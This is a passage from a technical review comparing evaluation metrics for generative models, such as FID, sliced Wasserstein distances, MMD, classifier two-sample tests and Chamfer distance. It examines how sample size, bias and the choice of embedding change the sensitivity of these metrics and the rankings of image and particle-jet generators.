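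Matching moments also fools both reduced versions of FID more easily than it fools FID itself, and MIND resisted this attack best. At 5,000 samples, computing MIND takes less than a hundredth of the time that computing FID takes, not counting image generation.

### Looking for better slices

If most random directions miss a sparse error, an obvious remedy is to look for one that doesn't. Deshpande, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs*, replace the average over directions with a maximum:

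$$\text{max-}SW_2^2(P,Q)=\max_{\|u\|=1}W_2^2\left(u^\top P,\;u^\top Q\right).$$

The motivating example is a generator that matches a Gaussian except for a shift along one direction. Gradient descent on random slices corrected the shift very slowly, and progress slowed further as the dimension d grew. Using the direction of the shift as the only slice corrected it quickly.

Taking the maximum over slices instead of the average removes the dilution. Generator A, whose mean is off by $\sqrt{0.5}$ in one coordinate, has a squared max-sliced distance of 0.5 in any dimension. Generator B, whose first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, has a squared max-sliced distance of 1. The max-sliced distance therefore ranks A first, as FID does, whereas the average over slices ranks B first at d = 100.

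With a finite sample, however, the search also finds directions in which the samples differ by chance. For a perfect generator, the direction joining the two sample means already gives a squared distance of about 2d/n when every variance is 1. At d = 2,048 and n = 1,000 that is 4.1, compared with 0.0063 for the average slice. The direction found may also differ greatly from that of the real error. For generator A, the line between the sample means is typically about 70 degrees from the true shift at n = 1,000, and still about 22 degrees from it at n = 50,000.

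A better estimator can't remove this cost. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that even when two distributions differ along only one direction, any estimator of the Wasserstein distance has a worst-case error of at least order $\sqrt{d/n}$. That is still much better than $n^{-1/d}$.

Other results describe the max-sliced distance as nearly or entirely independent of dimension. *Max-sliced Wasserstein concentration and uniform ratio bounds of empirical measures on RKHS* (Han, Rush and Wiesel, 2024) proves rates close to $n^{-1/2}$ even in spaces that can have infinitely many dimensions, and *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds in such spaces. These findings are compatible with an error that scales as $d/n$, because the expected squared distance between two sample means is $2T/n$, where $T$ is the total variance across coordinates.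 This equals $2d/n$ when every coordinate has variance 1.

Searching for the best direction is well worthwhile for some errors. At d = 2,048 and n = 10,000, the best direction for generator B gives a squared distance of about 1, while chance differences for a perfect generator are of order 2d/n, or 0.4. The search should therefore detect B's variance error with 10,000 samples, whereas the average slice needs about 110,000 and would almost certainly miss the error at 10,000. The search helps much less with a mean shift, because the average slice already uses the full distance between the sample means.

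Finding the best direction is also a hard optimization problem. Nietert and colleagues prove that a simple gradient method gets close to a point where small changes of direction no longer help, but that point may not be the overall maximum. Their method for finding the overall maximum takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. A search that misses the maximum gives too low a score, and the shortfall can differ between generators.

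Some variants choose directions without a full search. One gives more weight to random slices that show larger differences. Another uses slices close to the line between a random generated sample and a random real one. These methods need less computation, but Tran and colleagues point out that they no longer give a true distance. Lines between samples help when the data lie in a few directions, but when 2,048 coordinates vary equally, such a line is almost a random direction, so using it helps little.

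Nonlinear slices replace the projection $u^\top x$ with a curved function of x. Bischoff and colleagues also mention projections suited to particular data, such as frequency components for time series and local patches for images. A well-chosen function can reveal an error that linear slices dilute, and it requires no search if the evaluator fixes it in advance. Fitting the function to the samples again risks picking out chance differences between them. An evaluator can reduce that risk by choosing the slice on one half of the samples and computing the score on the other, as a classifier two-sample test does, but then each step has only half the data.

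## Which metric looks most sensitive at a given sample size?

No metric was the most sensitive in every controlled comparison. On Inception embeddings with at most 10,000 samples, ordinary FID was less sensitive than a sliced distance or MMD. On particle-physics data with fewer features and larger samples, a bias-corrected Fréchet distance was usually at least as sensitive as both. Classifiers detected a shift in one coordinate out of a thousand, but barely responded to some changes that a Fréchet distance detected easily. Most of these conflicts come from differences in experimental design.

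### Samples of a few dozen to a few thousand

Bischoff and colleagues tested the sliced distance, MMD and C2ST on two simple tasks, using 50 to 4,000 samples from each distribution and five runs at each size. In one task, the reference data came from a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, and the generator was a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. In the other, the reference data came from a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the generator was identical except that its first coordinate had a mean of 1. They compared each generator's score with the score of a second sample of reference data.

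With 50 samples, none of the three metrics could distinguish the single Gaussian from the reference data. C2ST stayed near 0.5, the score a perfect generator would get, while the sliced distance and MMD were nonzero even between two reference samples. By 1,000 samples, all three metrics had stabilized and could separate the generator from the reference data. The ten-dimensional mean shift took fewer samples to detect, and no metric was clearly better at detecting it.

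A supplementary experiment used only 8 to 80 samples. When all ten means were off by 1, eight samples were enough for all three metrics. When only one mean was off, or only the shape was wrong, all three did poorly. Shifting ten coordinates instead of one multiplies the squared distance between the means by ten, so the signal-to-noise formula for MMD predicts that it needs about a tenth as many samples.

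### One wrong coordinate among a thousand

The same team then fixed n at 10,000, shifted one mean by 1, and raised the dimension from 5 to 1,000. As d grew, the generator's sliced distance and MMD became hard to tell from those of a second reference sample. Only C2ST still clearly separated the two. When they shifted every mean instead, the sliced distance separated them much better, because every slice then contained part of the error.

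MMD was at a disadvantage in this experiment because its bandwidth stayed at 10 for every d, although the typical distance between two samples grows from about 3 at d = 5 to about 45 at d = 1,000. In separate tests with 2, 10 and 100 dimensions, the median heuristic gave bandwidths close to those that best separated the distributions. A linear kernel, which has no bandwidth, still worked reasonably well for mean shifts in high dimensions.

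But even with the fixed bandwidth, very small scores can still reveal the generator's shift. By the formulas in the earlier sections, the shifted generator's squared MMD should fall from about 0.009 at d = 5 to 0.0000005 at d = 1,000. The noise also shrinks, and at d = 1,000 the score is still about 100 times the noise. The squared sliced distance, with the 100 directions used here, should fall from 0.2 to about 0.0017, while a second reference sample scores about 0.0007. The difference is several times the noise, but both values look like zero on an axis that runs up to 0.2.

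C2ST results are easier to interpret because they have a fixed scale. The best possible accuracy against this generator is 69% in any dimension, and even at d = 1,000, a simple linear classifier trained on 8,000 samples from each distribution should reach about 67%. The experiment shows that raw sliced distances and MMD values are hard to interpret in high dimensions, but a permutation test on the same samples should still detect the shift with any of the three metrics.

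C2ST is also much slower. The whole dimension experiment took about 1.5 seconds of computing for the sliced distance, 80 seconds for MMD and 1,500 seconds for C2ST.

### How classifier scores fail at both ends of the scale

A C2ST near 0.5 may only mean that the classifier is weak, as in the earlier case of a network with too few training samples. Too few hidden units had the same effect. Since a low score makes a generator look good, a researcher can get a flattering result by putting little effort into the classifier.

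The score can even fall below 0.5. Bischoff and colleagues trace this to near-duplicates between the generated and reference sets. If one copy is in the classifier's training split and the other is in its test split, a classifier that has memorized the first copy's label will mislabel the second. A generator that copies its training images could therefore score below 0.5 if the evaluator uses those images as reference data.

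In high dimensions the opposite problem appears, because many tiny errors add up. Suppose a generator of independent standard Gaussians has every mean off by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best classifier's accuracy is then $\Phi(0.125\sqrt d)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian:

| d | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 89% |
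| 1,000 | 99.996% |

At d = 1,000, a second generator with errors twice as large would also score 100% on a few thousand held-out samples, so C2ST could not rank the two. The squared distance between means would rank them easily, with 62.5 for the better generator and 250 for the worse.

Bischoff and colleagues produced this kind of tie with images of the handwritten digit 1. They fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the pixels. The mixture's images looked better, but a classifier distinguished both models' images from real ones with an accuracy of 1.0 on about 4,000 held-out images.

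Classifier accuracies are difficult to compare even when they are below 100%. Kansal, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, point out that the evaluator trains a new classifier for each generator, so the accuracies aren't all measured the same way. Training is also random and depends on settings unrelated to the generators.

### Inception embeddings

Bischoff and colleagues also compared ImageNet test images with the output of a diffusion model, using Inception embeddings. FID was distinctly worse for the generated images than for real ones only above about 2,000 samples, close to the embedding's 2,048 dimensions. The other distances separated the two sets with fewer samples.

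A second comparison used only real photographs. FID rated two sets of non-dog images as further apart than a set of dogs and a set of non-dogs. All the other distances ranked the two pairs correctly. Bischoff and colleagues conclude that FID may be poor at detecting clear differences between distributions, but bias offers a simpler explanation. Two random sets of non-dogs differ only by chance, so their whole score is bias. That bias is probably larger for non-dogs than for dogs, because hundreds of classes vary more than breeds of one animal.

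All the distances, including FID, were sensitive to missing classes. The researchers generated images from 10 to 1,000 ImageNet classes and compared them with the full test set. As a control, they removed images at random. The generated sets scored as well as the control only when they covered at least 800 classes.

Berthet and colleagues estimated their two error rates from 512 trials per setting, drawing each sample from a fixed pool of 100,000 real images or 50,000 generated ones. MIND needed about 5,000 samples to reliably score generated images worse than real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000.

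Bias may explain part of FID's difficulty. Based on the values of K estimated earlier for Inception embeddings, bias would add roughly 13 points to both scores at n = 5,000. If the generated images vary less than real ones, bias adds less to the generated images' score, which should be the higher of the two.

The other tests asked each metric to put several sets of images in the right order:

- **Training checkpoints:** five stages of one diffusion model's training.
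- **Blur:** five strengths of Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1 pixel.
- **Occlusion:** five small squares placed at random on each 64 × 64 image, at four opacities from 5% to 20%.
- **Mixing:** five sets in which 1% to 10% of the ImageNet images had been replaced by photographs of celebrities' faces.

A trial counted as correct only if the whole order was right, so with five sets, random guessing would succeed on average once in 120 trials. On the checkpoints, MMD did about as well as MIND and sliced FID. On the three kinds of damage, MIND and MMD did equally well at 5,000 samples and above, and FID did worse on all three.

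Berthet and colleagues propose MIND, but MMD performs equally well in their tests. The tests therefore do not favour MIND over every rival, and FID's weakness in them is not by itself a reason to choose MIND. MIND's advantages over MMD are that it takes less computation and has no bandwidth to set. The checkpoint test assumes that later checkpoints are better, which is likely for widely spaced stages but not guaranteed. Because the trials draw on the same pools, their samples overlap, so fresh images would probably give somewhat higher error rates at large n.

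### Particle jets

Physicists use generative models to replace slow simulations of particle collisions. Unlike with photographs, an accurate simulator can supply large reference samples, and physicists already know which quantities matter, so they can use a short list of physical features instead of the neural embedding.

Kansal and colleagues tested several metrics on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from high-energy collisions. They described each jet by 36 physical features and distorted the data in seven ways. Some distortions changed only the distribution of jet masses, while others altered the particles inside each jet. They used the extrapolated version of the Fréchet distance and computed MMD with a fourth-degree polynomial kernel.

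The table gives each metric's significance for five of the distortions. Significance is how many standard deviations the score lay above the average for undistorted jets. The last column gives the AUC of a classifier trained on the particles themselves. The AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random distorted jet as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

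| Distortion | Fréchet | MMD | Full Wasserstein | Classifier AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet masses smeared | 580 | 30 | 6 | 0.52 |
| Tail of the mass distribution removed | 66 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| All particle features smeared | 610 | 70 | 14 | 0.97 |
| Particle momenta smeared | 64 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| Particle momenta shifted upwards | 830 | 360 | 4 | 0.99 |

The Fréchet distance had the highest significance for all seven distortions, but the metrics did not use the same amount of data. Each extrapolated Fréchet distance combined 200 separate scores, 20 at each of ten sample sizes starting at 20,000. The full Wasserstein distance became too slow beyond a few thousand samples. The significances therefore compare what the metrics can achieve in practice, not their sensitivity at a given n.

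Kansal and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had no sensitivity to changes in the mass distribution, which is too strong for two of the three changes. With 10,000 held-out jets on each side, the noise in an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.004, so an AUC of 0.52 would be clearly above chance. The AUC is low because the altered samples still consist of genuine jets, mixed in slightly wrong proportions, so no classifier can do much better than guess about any one jet. The third change, removing the tail, left the AUC at 0.50.

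The Fréchet distance was no longer the most sensitive metric when the error lay outside the mean and covariance. In a two-dimensional test, Kansal and colleagues compared a Gaussian with two mixtures that shared its mean and covariance. The significances were 1.3 and 0 for the Fréchet distance, 2.3 and 16 for MMD, and 5.2 and 44 for the full Wasserstein distance. MMD could distinguish the mixtures from the Gaussian with the fourth-degree kernel, but not with the cubic kernel that KID uses.

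The team also compared two trained jet generators, MPGAN and GAPT. The Fréchet distance, multiplied by 1,000, was 0.30 ± 0.06 for MPGAN and 0.66 ± 0.09 for GAPT, compared with 0.08 ± 0.03 for real jets. MMD could not separate the two generators. A one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between particle momenta put GAPT slightly ahead, but by less than its error. Kansal and colleagues recommend using the Fréchet distance together with MMD and one-dimensional distances. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024), a community comparison of fast detector simulators, uses their versions of the Fréchet distance and MMD.

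### The smallest error each metric can detect

Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024) compared metrics more fairly in *Refereeing the Referees*. They gave every metric the same samples, controlled each distortion with a single number ε, and searched for the smallest ε that each metric could detect. They set the detection thresholds by scoring 10,000 pairs of undistorted samples with each metric. The data were correlated Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians in 5, 20 and 100 dimensions, with n from 10,000 to 100,000.

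These are the smallest detectable values of ε for correlated Gaussians with d = 20 and n = 50,000, at 95% confidence. Lower is better, but ε means something different in each row, so only values within a row are comparable.

| Distortion | Sliced Wasserstein | MMD | Extrapolated Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means shifted | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Standard deviations enlarged | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
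| Correlations weakened | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Random noise added | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

For the first two distortions, the differences are within the uncertainties. The Fréchet distance had a large lead in Kansal and colleagues' experiment but is nearly tied here, which is consistent with unequal amounts of data having caused much of that lead.

Weakened correlations are the exception. The Fréchet distance detected an ε about six times smaller than the other two metrics could. If the detectable ε falls as $1/\sqrt n$, as it does when a metric's signal grows as ε² and its noise falls as 1/n, the others would need more than 30 times as many samples to match it. The Fréchet distance was clearly the most sensitive to this distortion in every dimension and at every sample size.

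The structure of the data helps to explain this. Grossi and colleagues took the correlations from a mixture of five clusters, whose centres span at most four directions, so the other 16 directions have little variance. Weakening the correlations adds variance in those 16. Because the Fréchet distance compares standard deviations, it responds more to added variance in a direction that had almost none than to the same amount in a direction that already varied a lot. A random slice mixes all 20 directions, and the few with large variance make the change harder to detect.

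All the metrics were far from the theoretical optimum. A likelihood-ratio test, which uses the exact densities of both distributions, detected mean shifts about nine times smaller than any metric in the table could. An evaluator can't use that test on a black-box generator, but it shows how much information the samples contained.

On the mixtures, a much simpler metric was often the most sensitive. Grossi and colleagues computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, for each coordinate and averaged the results. At d = 20 and n = 50,000, this average detected a mean shift of 0.005, while the other metrics detected only shifts of 0.036 or more. Some clusters were probably extremely narrow in some coordinates, so a tiny shift moved many points past a given value. But the average can't detect differences in correlations, because it compares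 each coordinate separately.

Grossi and colleagues then repeated the tests on jets. With three features per jet and n = 50,000, changing the units mattered more than changing the metric. In the original units, momentum and mass have much larger values than the jet's angle, so they dominate any squared distance. After the researchers rescaled every feature to a variance of 1, the smallest weakening of correlations that each metric could detect fell from 0.22 to 0.006 for the Fréchet distance, from 0.31 to 0.05 for the sliced distance, and from 0.80 to 0.08 for MMD.

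### Why the studies favour different metrics

| Error | d | n | Most sensitive metric | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape, same mean and covariance | 2 | 1,000–4,000 | Sliced distance, MMD and C2ST all succeed | Bischoff and colleagues |
| One mean shifted | 10 | 50–4,000 | No clear winner among the same three | Bischoff and colleagues |
| One mean shifted | 1,000 | 10,000 | C2ST, judged by raw scores | Bischoff and colleagues |
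| Generated instead of real images | 2,048 | 5,000 | MIND, ahead of FID | Berthet and colleagues |
| Blur, occlusion or mixing | 2,048 | 5,000–10,000 | MIND and MMD | Berthet and colleagues |
| Means shifted, correlated Gaussians | 20 | 50,000 | Near-tie | Grossi and colleagues |
| Correlations weakened | 5–100 | 10,000–100,000 | Extrapolated Fréchet | Grossi and colleagues |
| Distorted jets | 36 | Differs by metric | Extrapolated Fréchet | Kansal and colleagues |

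The studies disagree most about the Fréchet distance, which ranked last in sensitivity on images and first on jets. For images, Berthet and colleagues used the ordinary, biased estimate at n = 5,000, about 2.4 samples per dimension. For jets, Kansal and colleagues had more than 500 samples per dimension and used extrapolation to remove the bias. With that many samples, a full covariance matrix can be estimated with little error, and its entries reveal the generator's errors that have less effect on sliced and kernel metrics.

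Which metric looks most sensitive also depends on the type of error. Mean-only FID did well in Berthet and colleagues' checkpoint test, so the differences between checkpoints must show up clearly in the mean embedding. Such a test favours metrics that give most of their weight to the mean.

A generator with errors only in its correlations could reverse the result. In the earlier example with 1,024 wrongly correlated pairs of coordinates, the sliced score would be only about twice its noise at n = 5,000 with 1,000 directions, while FID's gap should be far larger than its noise. None of the image tests isolated this kind of error.

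MMD did poorly in Bischoff and colleagues' high-dimensional task but well on images. These results are also consistent, because the first comparison used raw scores at a fixed bandwidth, while the second was based on the number of ranking errors, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

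## Do real generators change places when the metric or the embedding changes?

Real generators do change places, and changing the embedding usually reorders them more than changing the distance. Among 28 recent ImageNet generators, switching the Fréchet distance from Inception to a newer network reverses the order of 29% of pairs, including some that FID separates clearly. Keeping the newer network but switching to a nearest-neighbour distance reverses only 7% to 11%.

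### Nine generators in one embedding

Bischoff and colleagues compared nine generators with the ImageNet test set, using the same Inception embeddings for every metric. GENIE, a diffusion model, and a consistency model, which needs only one or a few steps per image, had both learned from ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. The researchers shrank the larger images of the other seven to that size. Each score is an average over three random subsets of 40,000 embeddings, and lower is better:

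| Generator | FID | Sliced distance | Linear MMD | Polynomial MMD | C2ST (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 5.1 | 0.023 | 0.25 | 11,000 | 0.72 |
| Consistency model | 5.3 | 0.022 | 0.23 | 16,000 | 0.77 |
| VQDM | 9.8 | 0.040 | 0.52 | 22,000 | 0.85 |
| Midjourney | 10 | 0.045 | 0.61 | 29,000 | 0.95 |
| Glide | 11 | 0.049 | 0.62 | 32,000 | 0.85 |
| ADM | 11 | 0.051 | 0.63 | 34,000 | 0.85 |
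| Wukong | 11 | 0.048 | 0.62 | 37,000 | 0.86 |
| BigGAN | 12 | 0.053 | 0.63 | 31,000 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12 | 0.050 | 0.64 | 31,000 | 0.86 |

Every metric ranks GENIE and the consistency model in the top two. FID, the polynomial MMD and the neural classifier rank GENIE first, while the sliced distance, the linear MMD, a Gaussian-kernel MMD and a nearest-neighbour classifier rank the consistency model first.

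A simple explanation for the split is that the consistency model has the better mean and GENIE the better spread and correlations. The Gaussian kernel's bandwidth of 64 was wide enough to make it nearly linear, so the Gaussian MMD mostly compares means. Dividing GENIE's linear MMD by 64² gives 0.000061, which is most of its Gaussian score of 0.000070. In FID, the squared distance between means contributes only about 5% of GENIE's score. Bischoff and colleagues note that the sliced distance and the Gaussian MMD can detect any difference between distributions, while FID and the polynomial MMD compare only the first two or three moments. That distinction doesn't explain the split, because the consistency model also scores better on the linear MMD, which compares only means.

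Most of the other swaps are between generators with nearly equal scores. FID and the sliced distance rank 2 of the 32 pairs with different FIDs in opposite orders. FID and the polynomial MMD do so for 6 pairs, and in each of these one generator has an FID of 11 and the other has 12.

Midjourney is the exception, ranking fourth on FID but last on the neural classifier. The neural classifier's accuracy on Midjourney's images was 0.95, well above the next highest, 0.87. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on them was 0.82, about the same as for the other text-to-image models. The neural network may have found a small, consistent trace in Midjourney's images that barely affects the distances, but nobody tested this.

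In the chest X-ray comparison described earlier, all four metrics ranked the GAN above Stable Diffusion, but only C2ST showed a large difference between the GAN's images and real ones. The comparison used 512-number embeddings from CheXzero, a version of CLIP adapted to chest X-rays. Bischoff and colleagues think Stable Diffusion did worse because its images were unrealistically sharp and had garbled text where real X-rays have labels. The GAN's images also had artifacts, and a classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting one reliable artifact, even if everything else looks right.

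### How many dimensions does an embedding have?

As noted earlier, an embedding with most of its variance in a few directions behaves, for MMD, as if it had far fewer coordinates. To put a number on this, take a covariance matrix with eigenvalues $l_1,\dots,l_d$. The noise in a comparison of means is then proportional to $\sqrt{\sum l_i^2}$. Spreading the same total variance evenly over r directions would give the same noise if

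$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_i l_i\right)^2}{\sum_i l_i^2}.$$

This r is the embedding's effective dimension for metrics that mainly compare means, such as MMD with a wide kernel.

If the i-th direction has variance proportional to 1/i, then r is about 41 for 2,048 coordinates. FID's bias depends on a different sum, in which low-variance directions count for more. By the leading-order formula given earlier, the same eigenvalues produce as much covariance bias as about 690 directions of equal variance. An embedding can therefore have a low effective dimension for MMD and a high one for FID.

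| Coordinates | Effective dimension for MMD's noise | Effective dimension for FID's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 41 | 690 |
| 4,096 | 48 | 1,275 |

Doubling the number of coordinates in this example barely affects MMD's noise but nearly doubles the effective dimension for FID's bias. Real embeddings will have different eigenvalues, so these numbers only show how much the two effective dimensions can differ.

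### Which errors survive the embedding?

An error in an image affects the score only if it changes the image's embedding. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of an image most influence the Fréchet distance. With Inception, the influential regions in photographs of faces were typically outside the face, and in photographs of bedrooms they centred on a single object. A badly drawn mouth might therefore hardly change FID. DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, usually responded to the structure of the whole image as well as to its main objects.

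An error that the embedding preserves can still count for more or less, because the embedding sets the scale of each feature. Unlike the accuracy of the best possible classifier, FID, MMD and the sliced distance all depend on that scale, just as they depended on the units of the jet data.

Yang and colleagues compared embeddings on one generator, pMF-B, which makes each image in a single step. Its Fréchet distance from the training images was 2.0 times that of real validation images with Inception, 10.1 times with DINOv2 and 31.0 times with SigLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

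### What people find realistic

Stein and colleagues tested these embeddings against the judgement of more than 1,000 paid participants, using images from 41 generators trained on four collections of photographs. At least 25 participants judged each generator. Each participant saw 100 real and 100 generated images, one at a time, and labelled each one real or fake. The human error rate is the fraction of wrong answers, so a generator would score 50% if nobody could distinguish its images from real ones.

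On ImageNet, the human error rate was 15% for StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and 29% for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. Their FIDs were close, at 2.09 and 1.92, in a later evaluation by Vashist and colleagues. Except on the small CIFAR-10 images, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between human error rates and any common metric computed with Inception. They also concluded that FID was not rewarding the GANs for greater variety. GigaGAN, for example, had less variety within each class than most of the diffusion models but still got a better FID.

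They recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2, which they say solves the discrepancy with human judgement. Their own scores show that how well this works depends on the type of image. The table counts the pairs of generators that the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 embeddings orders differently from the human error rate:

| Images | Generators | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 8 | 1 of 28 |
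| ImageNet | 11 | 10 of 55 |
| Faces | 9 | 13 of 36 |

Some of these pairs have nearly equal error rates, so their order may be due to chance. But on faces, a GAN called InsGen ranked second of the nine generators at fooling people, with an error rate of 25.5%, and sixth under DINOv2.

A metric can disagree with the human judgments without being at fault, because people judged only realism. DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance had the highest human error rate on ImageNet, 33%, but its images vary less within each class. The DINOv2 distance ranks it second, behind DiT-XL/2 with weaker guidance, which seems reasonable because the score should also count variety.

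Bias doesn't explain these rankings either. Stein and colleagues also extrapolated each DINOv2 distance to unlimited samples. This lowered the scores of the 11 ImageNet generators by 7.8 to 9.3 and left their order unchanged.

CMMD, which Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking FID* (2024), replaces Inception with CLIP and the Fréchet distance with MMD. If CMMD and FID rank two generators differently, either replacement, or both, could be responsible. Stein and colleagues varied the embedding and the distance separately. Within a given embedding, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the generators almost identically, but the rankings changed with the embedding. CLIP is therefore probably responsible for most of the difference between CMMD and FID. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison used KID's cubic kernel, and CMMD's wide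 Gaussian kernel gives even more weight to the mean.

The choice of CLIP network matters too. In the same study, a large CLIP model matched human judgments much better than Inception did, but a smaller one matched them poorly.

### Generators trained on the metric

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the embedding in another way, by training copies of pMF-B further, each to lower the Fréchet distance in a different embedding. None of these copies used CLIP in training, so CLIP can serve as an independent check. The last column is the Fréchet distance in the CLIP embedding, divided by the value for real validation images.

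| Embedding used in training | FID | Ratio in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 |

FID and CLIP rank the five trained copies in exactly opposite orders, and the gaps are large. FID puts the SigLIP copy almost ten times as far from the training data as the Inception copy, but CLIP puts it about half as far. The distance has the same formula in both columns, so only the embedding can explain the reversal. CLIP may favour the SigLIP copy because both networks learn from captions, but that wouldn't explain why the copies trained with MAE and DINOv2 also beat the Inception copy. (MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images.)

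This case is extreme, because each copy had learned to do well in one particular embedding, but it shows that a large improvement in FID can come with worse images by other measures. Training on the Inception distance lowered the FID of another generator, JiT-H, from 1.97 to 0.72, but Vashist and colleagues found that its Fréchet distance in DINOv2 rose from 80 to 124. The same training lowered the FID of pMF-H, a larger version of pMF-B, from 2.29 to 0.72, and its DINOv2 distance also fell, from 111 to 68. An evaluator who had only the FIDs could not have told which generator had improved by both measures.

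Yang and colleagues also asked people to choose between generated and real images. The participants preferred real validation images to images from even the best generator in the study, a version of pMF-H trained on three embeddings at once. FID ranks this generator well ahead of the real images, at 0.77 against 1.68. Averaging the ratios in six embeddings gives 1.89 for the generator and 1 for real images, which matches the human preference.

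### Separating the embedding from the distance

Reversals among ordinary generators are smaller, but many are still clear. Vashist and colleagues scored 28 ImageNet generators, counting different sizes and step counts of one model separately. They drew 100,000 images per generator in each of three runs. They computed the Fréchet distance with both Inception and DINOv2 to isolate the effect of the embedding.

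They also computed their own metric, the **Chamfer distance**, in the same DINOv2 embedding, which isolates the effect of the distance. It has two parts. Chamfer-fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, so it measures realism. Chamfer-coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one, and it measures how much of the real range the generator covers. Counting the pairs that change order in their published scores, and leaving out ties, gives:

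| Change | Kept the same | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Inception to DINOv2 | Fréchet distance | 108 of 375 (29%) |
| Fréchet distance to Chamfer-fidelity | DINOv2 | 42 of 378 (11%) |
| Fréchet distance to Chamfer-coverage | DINOv2 | 28 of 376 (7%) |

Some of the reversals in the first row involve wide gaps. RAR-XL, which builds an image piece by piece, has an FID of 1.19 and DiT-XL/2 has one of 1.92, but their DINOv2 distances are 263 and 109. RAR-XL and two sizes of Drifting, a one-step generator, account for nearly half of the 108 reversals. These models do much better with Inception than with DINOv2.

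Yang and colleagues' scores show a similar pattern. For 22 published generators and settings, FID and the six-embedding average rank 57 of 229 pairs (25%) in opposite orders. Nearly half of those 57 pairs again involve two versions of Drifting.

Changing only the distance can also reverse a clear gap between two generators. Four-step IMM has a better Fréchet distance in DINOv2 than RandAR-XL (163 against 243, where lower is better). RandAR-XL scores better on Chamfer-fidelity, but IMM still scores better on Chamfer-coverage. These results are compatible if RandAR-XL makes more realistic images and IMM covers more of the range of real images.

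Noise and bias explain little of this. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of FID was at most 0.08 for any generator, though repeated sampling doesn't measure how much retraining would change the scores. We can check the effect of bias because Yang and colleagues computed FID from 50,000 images and Vashist and colleagues used 100,000. If K is about 33,000, as estimated earlier, doubling n should lower each FID by about 0.33. For ten generators that both teams scored, the drop was between 0.32 and 0.39, and no pair changed order. Bias can reverse a ranking, since the two trained DCGANs mentioned earlier changed places as n grew, but here doubling n lowered all the scores by nearly the same amount.

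### Nearest neighbours and hubs

Precision and recall are popular alternatives to a single score. To compute precision, an evaluator draws a ball around each real embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one ball. Recall swaps the roles of the two sets, so it measures how much of the real data the generator covers.

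In high dimensions, nearest neighbours can be misleading. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, describe the problem of **hubness**, in which a few points become the nearest neighbours of very many others while many points are nobody's neighbour. For a standard Gaussian, two independent samples are almost perpendicular, so

$$\|x-y\|^2\approx\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2.$$

A point slightly closer to the centre than usual is slightly closer to all the others, so it becomes a hub. More samples don't remove hubs. Reducing the number of coordinates doesn't either, unless it discards information, because hubness depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data.

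Salvy and colleagues demonstrate the effect with points on two hyperspheres. The real data put 60% of their points on one sphere and 40% on the other. The generated data swap the radii and the proportions, so the two sets never overlap. Every measure of fidelity or coverage should therefore be 0, but none of the standard measures was 0 in high dimensions.

An example with two spheres shows why. If 10,000 real points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 2,048 dimensions and the generated points lie on a sphere of radius 0.8 around the same centre, each real point is about 1.35 from its nearest real neighbour but only about $\sqrt{1+0.64}\approx1.28$ from a typical generated point. Nearly every generated point therefore falls inside nearly every real point's nearest-neighbour ball, and precision is 1. With circles of the same radii in two dimensions, the balls would be tiny and precision would be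 0.

Salvy and colleagues propose a remedy, GICDM, which rescales distances until every real point has the same average distance to its nearest neighbours. It then places the generated points on the same scale. With this correction, the scores in the two-sphere test stayed at 0.

Trained generators show how fragile precision can be. BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, has by far the worst DINOv2 Fréchet distance of the 28 generators, 743. With k = 1 and embeddings scaled to length one, its precision is 0.12, which is above Drifting-B's 0.11 and almost level with Drifting-L's 0.13. Those two models have Fréchet distances of 248 and 213. With k = 3, the scaling alone moves BigGAN a long way:

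| Precision, k = 3 | BigGAN | Priming-L | BigGAN's place among 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings scaled to length one | 0.29 | 0.45 | 26th |
| Embeddings not scaled | 0.46 | 0.46 | joint 15th |

Without scaling, BigGAN ties with Priming-L, a 2026 generator whose Fréchet distance is 88. BigGAN's unscaled embeddings may be shorter than real ones and so closer to everything, as in the sphere example, but Vashist and colleagues did not test this.

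Recall has similar problems. It ranks one-step IMM above DiT-XL/2, at 0.38 against 0.35, although Chamfer-coverage ranks it clearly lower. Recall also peaks at two IMM steps, while Chamfer-coverage keeps improving up to eight, as expected of a generator that refines its images.

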